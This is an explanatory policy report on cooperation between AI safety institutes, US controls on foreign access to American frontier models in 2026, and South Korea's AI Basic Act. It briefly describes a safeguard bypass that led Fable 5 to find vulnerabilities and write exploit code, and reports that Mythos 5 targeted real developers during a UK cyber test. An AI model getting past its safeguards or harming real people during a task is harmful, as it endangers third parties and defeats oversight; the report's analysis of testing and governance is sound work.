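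The British and American institutes discussed methods and findings but ran different tests. The British institute used 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private, while the American institute used only public ones. A developer cannot train a model on private tasks it has never seen. Running different tests also gave the institutes broader coverage, but it meant that neither repeated the other's tests to check the results.

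The scores are also hard to compare between the two exercises. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent on the American machine-learning test in the first exercise. It was a comparison model for o1 in the second, but the best score among the comparison models was 49 percent. On the British hacking tasks, the top score rose from 36 percent to 46 percent, even though all four comparison models had been part of the first exercise. The institutes may have changed their set-up or not run every comparison model on every test, and chance may also have contributed. The Network's pilot found gaps of this size on its reading test when three teams gave the same model different instructions.

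US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe or fit for release. They had little time, and tuning their agents mainly to the two versions of Sonnet could have made the other models look weaker. The version of o1 they received often failed to use its tools properly. They added simple aids to help it recover from errors, but thought a better-adjusted version might score higher.

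For o1, US AISI also brought in experts from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies. By working with the small American institute, its British counterpart could also benefit from knowledge elsewhere in the US government.

### A Chinese model in 2026

UK AISI's list of publications includes no further joint test with its American counterpart until July 2026, 19 months after the o1 report. The two may have worked together privately in the meantime. UK AISI continued to test American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published those results under its own name.

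The most recent published joint work is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice of the model's cyber capabilities before the weights were due.

The ExploitBench test measured how far the models got in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

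The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average number of steps is the more useful result. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

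UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

In 2024 the partners had tested American models before release, but this time they tested a rival country's model just after its release. CAISI had separately evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Such evaluations suit CAISI's newer task of examining foreign systems, but like the Network's tests of open-weight models, they do not give governments an early look at the most capable models.

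### The technology deals with Britain and Japan

The second Trump administration made its cooperation with partner institutes part of broader "Technology Prosperity Deals". Officials signed the British deal on 18 September 2025. The AI passage in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* mostly covers shared research programmes, infrastructure and exports.

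In the last item of that passage, the governments say they intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The two institutes are to work on best practice in metrology, the science of measurement, and on standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The wording on staff exchanges is firmer than in the 2024 memorandum, under which the institutes would only explore them, but the passage does not mention joint tests or sharing information about risks.

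The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The signed UK text doesn't contain the word "refocus", though the text of the deal with Japan does.

The British deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal fell through almost immediately because of disputes over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's 2 percent tax on digital services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, but the deal's future was still uncertain in late October. Companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal but have since abandoned some of it.

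A plan to improve AI measurement therefore depended, at least on paper, on settling a dispute about food and taxes, but the institutes still tested Kimi K3 together while the deal was stalled. The deal leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, presumably including the 2024 memorandum, and the institutes did not need a minister's help to get access to Kimi K3.

Japan's deal had no such condition and took effect when both sides signed it in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) has a similar item, under which CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute are to work on measurement and industry standards, and to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors "to drive continued AI adoption". The item does not mention staff exchanges or joint tests. Elsewhere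 in the memorandum, the governments intend to promote understanding of each other's AI guidelines and harmonise practices where applicable, which could continue the work of the two crosswalks from 2024.

The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents the deal as a way to advance American interests through coordinated exports. Like the British deal, this one creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Donovan, a former official at the State Department and the White House science office, told the American Institute of Physics that such memoranda have much in common with earlier non-binding cooperation documents.

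The Japanese deal has nevertheless led to more activity than the British one, though mainly outside AI safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) reports cooperation on drug and biotechnology supply chains under the deal. The US Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes a research programme that builds on the deal and includes plans for laboratories run by AI and robots. The institutes have produced nothing comparable together under the deal.

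### Britain and Canada

In May 2024, Britain and Canada announced a partnership between their institutes, although Canada had yet to give details of its institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* said the governments would put measures in place for staff exchanges and share computing resources. UK AISI would give its Canadian counterpart part of its priority access to a British research computing service for their joint work. The governments also planned a memorandum of understanding.

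They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The British version of the statement, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), has the same commitments:

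- On risk information, the governments will improve their arrangements for sharing it, with "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
- On evaluation, they will hold regular exchanges about frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. They will only explore coordinated evaluations.
- On staff, they will explore exchanges between the institutes.
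- On technical standards, they will work on interoperable standards that help each country recognise good security practice, and identify priorities for common international ones.

The Five Eyes channels are the most important addition because they already give the two countries a secure way to exchange reports on subjects poorly suited to ordinary meetings between institutes, such as a model's ability to attack a particular power grid. Common standards could also spare a company from proving the same security measures twice, but only if the two governments recognise each other's checks, which they have not yet promised to do.

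The 2026 statement is weaker on staff exchanges than its predecessor. More than two years earlier, the governments promised to put measures in place for exchanges, but now they plan only to explore them. The new statement also omits shared computing. Officials may have settled these matters elsewhere or become more cautious, but the statement doesn't show whether the earlier promises were kept.

### Britain's newer partners

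Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security. She also said that UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos had attracted interest from many other governments (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain can act as an "honest broker" because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower.

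Britain signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, work on good evaluation practice and may exchange staff. The Australian institute was still being set up at the time (Australian Government, 2026), so Britain was partly helping to build it.

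Germany was at an even earlier stage, as its National Security Council decided to create an institute only on 8 June, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK and German governments agreed to share evaluation practice, align research priorities and exchange expertise in their *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, added that the cooperation reflects the powers of the EU AI Office.

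In the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, Britain and Japan promise to advance the science of evaluation through the larger Network. This avoids creating another set of methods but makes it hard to tell what their partnership adds.

### Which agreements led to work

Published joint evaluations are the clearest evidence that two institutes have done more than hold meetings. They are a narrow measure of cooperation, though, because institutes may also exchange warnings or staff without announcing it.

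| Agreement | What the text says about joint tests | Known joint evaluations by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, 2024 | At least one | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 |
| US–UK technology deal, 2025 | Nothing specific | None linked to the deal |
| US–Japan technology deal, 2025 | Nothing specific | None |
| UK–Canada, 2024 and 2026 | To be explored, in the 2026 text | None |
| UK–Australia memorandum, 2026 | Joint research, including on test methods | None |
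| UK–Germany statement, 2026 | Shared evaluation practice | None |

The Australian and German agreements are only about half a year old and the partner institutes are new, so it would be unfair to call them failures. The renewed Canadian partnership is less than two months old. Its 2024 version has had more time to produce results, but UK AISI's publication list shows no evaluation by the UK and Canadian institutes alone. Both did take part in the Network's joint exercises.

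The US–UK memorandum was no more binding than the others, but it probably led to more because both institutes had technical staff when they signed or soon afterwards, and each had its own arrangements with the developers. The 2024 tests required those arrangements as well as the memorandum. The partnership still depended on Washington, as Britain's 17-day loss of early access in autumn 2026 showed. Canada, Australia and Germany can learn testing methods from UK AISI, but they would still have to obtain unreleased American models themselves.

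## Foreign access to American AI models

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it before release only if the developer, usually an American company, lets them. A partnership between two institutes therefore does not give either of them a model to test. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg considers UK AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but even UK AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model.

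### What a tester needs

Time with a model before its launch is the hardest thing for testers to get. The American and British institutes were already short of time in their joint tests in 2024. Testers also need to finish early enough for the developer to act on what they find. When the American government objected to a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it cleared the model, with a new filter, 18 days later. A tester who found a similar weakness two days before a launch could only ask the company to postpone.

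Testers also need far more queries than most customers. With the Network's ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, testing one model on the 40 tasks in Cybench alone could use up to a billion tokens. An institute with an ordinary account might hit its usage limit long before finishing the tests.

Without technical detail, a tester can misread the results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic passes the blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. An institute that ran thousands of automated queries and overlooked the notices would partly be measuring Opus. It needs a version with few safeguards to find out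 what the underlying model can do. Testing the safeguards requires the public version and preferably an account of how the filters work.

The test environment must protect an unreleased model from theft and protect real systems from the model. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests from August to October 2026 after a July incident, which iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes.

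For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic has promised to give American government testers early access to the models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and supply a large amount of computing power. It made no matching promise to foreign institutes in the same announcement.

### The June executive order

The American review process began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its framework lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. A developer can also ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for one with advanced cyber capabilities. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires protections for the developer's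 secrets, including against leaks by government insiders.

The length of the government's head start was disputed. A draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Even a short head start matters to an ally. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch. If the American and British testers start together, each team has 40 days. If the British have to wait for a full 30-day American review, they have ten, unless the developer delays the launch and lets its competitors get ahead.

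Trump's order does not define "trusted partner." Its stated reasons for early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company or bank is therefore a more obvious candidate than a foreign testing institute, although the order does not exclude foreign institutes.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump's June order ruled out any licensing requirement for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to take two models off the market.

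Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest hacking models to use for defence. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

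Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, called a "deemed export". An engineer from Seoul working in San Francisco therefore lost access along with customers in Seoul. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction was apparently the first export control on particular AI models rather than the chips that run them, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

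The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. The company gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same attack code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the weakness look minor, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the change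 and considered them extremely strong.

The order was awkward for America's partners because UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Its British staff counted as foreign nationals under the order. Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments in its description of the directive.

### The return of the models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were American organisations listed in an attachment to the letter, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that his department had first examined "diversion risks", the danger that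 a model ends up with people who should not have it. It also described allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss of the models.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international Glasswing partners. The company had earlier planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

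The government also attached conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The provision for changed circumstances is broad enough that no foreign customer or tester could be sure of keeping access.

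OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal ban. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the company would begin with a restricted release. The next day, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

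Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process would also help allied institutes, which had no way to plan for a letter that took effect the same evening but could plan around a published timetable.

### Trusted partners at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick and other American officials about a way around the ban. Diplomats described an exemption for a limited number of trusted partners, which could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The allies argued that better access would help them defend their networks against rivals such as China. Access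 mattered particularly to European banks, because none had yet received Mythos and security experts feared that such a model could speed up attacks on banks.

In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The statement did not create the scheme. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit's technology lunch that both sides would gain if the EU could use the best models. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, and noted that their financial systems were connected. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

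Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding. A formal agreement had looked unlikely even before the summit. The United States opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial lead, according to Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*.

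American officials and their allies used "trusted partners" for different arrangements that month, which makes it easy to mistake one for another:

| Where the phrase appeared | Who would qualify | What they would get | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Not defined | Early access to covered frontier models | Developers and the US government |
| Evian talks, 15–17 June | Countries or companies | An exemption from the ban on foreign access | Not agreed by 17 June |
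| Lutnick's letter, 26 June | Listed American organisations | Mythos 5 without an export licence | The Commerce Department |

It is unclear whether the governments set up the scheme they discussed at Evian. Lutnick's letter used the same phrase nine days after the summit but covered only American organisations. On 1 July the European Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Britain's trouble in September is better evidence, because it shows that even a G7 member and close intelligence partner could not rely on any scheme that existed by then for early testing.

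South Korea's position was even less certain. It is not a G7 member, although President Lee Jae-myung attended the Evian summit. The talks had produced no criteria by 17 June, so it was unclear whether South Korea would qualify. A rule based on G7 membership would exclude it, while one based on security ties or on particular companies might not. Korea AISI has a separate agreement with OpenAI, but the events of June showed that the American government can override a company's arrangements with foreign partners.

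### How the American review took shape

Trump's June order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise the review, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The process covers only closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details. Foreign institutes, which could not download these models, were therefore waiting on a procedure whose rules they might never see.

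The government was also becoming more involved in choosing who could use a model after the review. CNBC reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and its OpenAI counterpart, Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises that report and identifies the government programme as Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

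A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next launch may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, and after June such companies also knew that the Commerce Department could issue an order. This would explain how the White House could affect British testing in September without using any legal power.

### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for approved Glasswing members. It had not given UK AISI the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

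Anthropic's reported decision to skip UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1 could have been a one-off. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the news about Mythos 5.1. The article suggested judging by what happened at Anthropic's next launch.

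On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models launched that week. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

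The request also casts doubt on the first reports that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1. The company's launch announcement limited the model to American organisations and mentioned work with the US government to add international partners, so officials may have shaped the decision from the start. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear how much of the decision was its own.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

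The last claim is hard to reconcile with earlier events that year. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, in the same weeks as the American government, and had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Perhaps the Americans had always gone first but had previously finished early enough for the British to follow, and in September their review took up all the time before launch. It is at least as likely that officials began to enforce the order of testing more strictly as the models became better at hacking.

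The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House's wishes. This account comes from a Reuters story on the Telegraph's report, which The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had immediately answered Reuters' questions. Reuters saw the change as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Two days earlier, the task force that follows up on the White House accord had told developers to report security incidents.

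Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched without a British test 40 days before 11 October. The reversal removed only the American objection. UK AISI again relied on each company's consent, and the White House had not promised to refrain from another such request.

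### Should American systems come first?

Washington has a reasonable security argument for its position. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software gives its first users a chance to repair their systems before others can attack them. Each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that the model or its findings could leak. The American government is also responsible first for American hospitals and power grids. Britain would probably want the same head start if the leading developers were British.

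The argument for delaying general access is stronger than the argument for withholding a model from government testers. UK AISI needs access to a model to test it under controlled conditions, and Britain already exchanges secret intelligence with the United States through Five Eyes. Many of the flaws a model finds are in software that both countries use, so if British testers found one first, the Americans could fix it too. Washington could let allied institutes test models at the same time as American testers and still keep most of its head start by delaying wider access for foreign companies.

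Testing in parallel would also avoid the delay described above, which leaves a British team with ten days instead of 40. In ten days, an institute might quickly check for hacking skills but would have to drop slower work, such as asking biologists to judge how much the model helps with an experiment. If the launch goes ahead on schedule, allied governments learn about the remaining risks at the same time as the public.

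A second team is valuable even if the first is excellent. If two teams each have an independent 60 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, one team alone will miss it 40 percent of the time, but both will miss it only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Real teams share methods and blind spots, so the gain is smaller. The US government, UK AISI and several private groups tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, and within days of it the government received a report from Amazon of a bypass. More testing by the same teams might not have found it, because it took a different group trying something else. Losing UK AISI would be especially damaging because it has more staff and money than CAISI.

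The October reversal did not address the allies' other complaint, which is about their dependence on American technology. On 3 June, before the Commerce order, the European Commission proposed laws to support European chips and cloud computing, and von der Leyen warned against relying on others for the technology behind hospitals and energy grids. Two weeks later, at Evian, she argued for access to American models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls so that all of them apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". An EU spokesman said the bloc wanted a regular dialogue with Washington on frontier models but that European law was "not up for negotiation".

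Some governments hope to depend less on American companies by supporting their own. Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance in 2026, after which Canada's Cohere announced that it would buy the German developer Aleph Alpha. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American industry where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from that approach. Domestic models would protect a country from a sudden loss of service, but its testers would still need access to American ones, because a criminal can use an American model to attack a German hospital even if the hospital uses a German one.

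Britain could also make testing compulsory, which would require new legislation. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". A law would help most with models that companies want to sell in Britain, but could do little about a model offered only to American organisations. The EU AI Office's power to evaluate models on the European market probably has the same limit. A British law could also conflict with an American export control. If Britain required Anthropic to hand over a model and the United States forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market, and it is unlikely to defy its own government.

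Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want UK AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help private British testing firms get started, define what those firms must be able to do before they check AI in critical infrastructure, and invest in neglected research, such as how to trace an AI agent's actions. Much of this work needs no permission from Washington, and it could make the institute more useful to American companies, which would give them a reason to keep sharing models. However, the British government could not use this work to find out what an unreleased model can do.

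## South Korea's AI law and safety institute

Britain would need a new law to make AI testing compulsory. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026, but it leaves the developers of very large models to test those models themselves. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes the AI industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). The rest regulates generative AI, AI in high-stakes fields such as health care and lending, and the largest models.

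The Act gives little detail. The government added a presidential decree, ministerial notices and guidelines, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes as a hierarchy under the Act. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Companies had seen drafts since September but had the final text for only one day before it applied. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the law, wrote the guidelines. They answer most practical questions but are not legally binding.

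### Who has to comply

The Act applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that use somebody else's AI to provide a product or service, according to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. A company can do both. The Act does not apply to companies that only try out an AI tool internally, or to AI used solely for defence or national security.

Foreign companies have to comply if their AI affects users in South Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government if it meets any one of three conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives in dollars as well as won:

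- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

A Californian company with $5 million in revenue and 50,000 Korean users a day would not need a representative, but it would still have to label its AI-generated images.

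### AI-generated content

A company that offers users generative or high-impact AI must tell them in advance that it uses AI, for example on the screen or in its terms of service. It must also label the output of generative AI. The label can be visible or machine-readable, such as a hidden watermark, but a company that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user once in words. If users can download or share the output, the label must be on the output itself.

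Deepfakes, meaning artificial sounds, images or videos that people could easily take for real, must carry a notice that people can see or hear. Under the guidelines, a video made entirely by AI shows a logo throughout, although a film-maker may use a less intrusive notice. These duties apply to the company that serves the user, not the developer of the underlying model, and do not apply where the use of AI is obvious.

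### High-impact AI

The Act lists ten areas in which AI can count as "high-impact": energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public bodies' decisions about people, and the assessment of schoolchildren. This list comes from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The government could have added more areas in the decree, but chose not to.

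A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The company assesses this before deploying the system. In many sectors the result depends largely on what the human supervisor does. For example, an AI system that scores loan applications for a bank will generally not be high-impact if a loan officer with real authority reviews each score and makes the decision, but it probably will be if the officer approves whatever the software recommends.

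A bank that is unsure can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. The answer does not bind a court. If the system is high-impact, the bank and the developer each have to:

- plan how to find and reduce risks;
- be able to explain, as far as technically possible, how the system reaches its results and what data it learned from;
- protect users, for instance by testing the system and handling complaints;
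- have people supervise it who can intervene;
- document all this and keep the records for five years.

Eichen notes that the EU puts most of the burden on the company that supplies a system, while South Korea divides the work according to who controls each stage. A bank that uses a developer's system, for example, can adopt much of the developer's work if it has not materially changed the system, but it has to arrange its own supervision and records.

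Companies must also "make efforts" to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights. They may reuse a comparable assessment done for the EU's AI Act or documents from ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. The ministry is still working out how to recognise specific frameworks. Allowing reuse goes further than NIST's crosswalks because work done under one framework can count towards a legal requirement in another.

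### Safety duties for very large models

The Act calls the largest models "high-performance AI". A model qualifies if it meets all three of the decree's conditions: its training used at least 10^26 FLOP, it is state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The threshold is the total number of operations in training. Some accounts of the law mistakenly give it as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

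The developer of such a model has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life. Under the guidelines, people independent of the development, business and marketing teams assess the risks, and the company updates its assessments every quarter. It also monitors for safety incidents, which include serious malfunctions and loss of control. It must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15.

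The developer must send the ministry documents on these measures within three months of determining that a model qualifies. That deadline does not depend on the launch date, so a developer could release a model before the ministry has seen the documents.

According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), officials called these duties a world first. That is true only if the comparison is limited to countries, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

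The duties may also have applied to nobody at first. The government believed in January that no existing model met the conditions, according to a press report reposted on Slashdot as *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

### The thresholds applied to one model

Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

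6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Korean guideline on advanced AI also mentions methods based on hardware logs, which can be used to check this figure. If 16,000 chips each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would do 6.4 × 10^18 per second and take about 65 days to reach the same total.

This model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of South Korea's threshold of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the South Korean threshold after about 42 trillion.

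In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risks has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) warns Korean companies that developers who do not use the Code of Practice may have to provide more evidence that they comply with the law.

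In South Korea, the same model does not meet the first of the three conditions, so its developer has none of the special safety duties. Other parts of the Act can still apply. If the developer runs a chatbot for Korean users, it must tell them they are dealing with AI and label the chatbot's output. If a hospital builds the model into a diagnostic system, the rules for high-impact AI may apply to both the hospital and the developer.

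California also uses 10^26, so the model falls below its threshold too. Japan has no threshold. The model could still count as a frontier model under the American government's classified hacking test.

Compute is useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a government can apply it without testing anything. But it measures the work that went into a model rather than the model's abilities. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, though it might be nearly as capable. Better training data and methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing, and a trained model can often do better on a hard problem if it has more time to work on it.

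South Korea's other two conditions can exempt a huge model that is harmless, but they cannot extend the law's special duties to a dangerous one that used less than 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk. South Korea's science ministry considered foreign thresholds when it chose its own, and its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites both the European and Californian figures. The ministry adopted California's figure, which probably made the law easier for American companies to accept but left South Korea with no special duties for models that the EU already supervises.

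### Fines and the first year

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Lee counts only four situations in which it applies, including failure to appoint a domestic representative. A company can also be fined for ignoring the ministry's order to stop or correct a violation.

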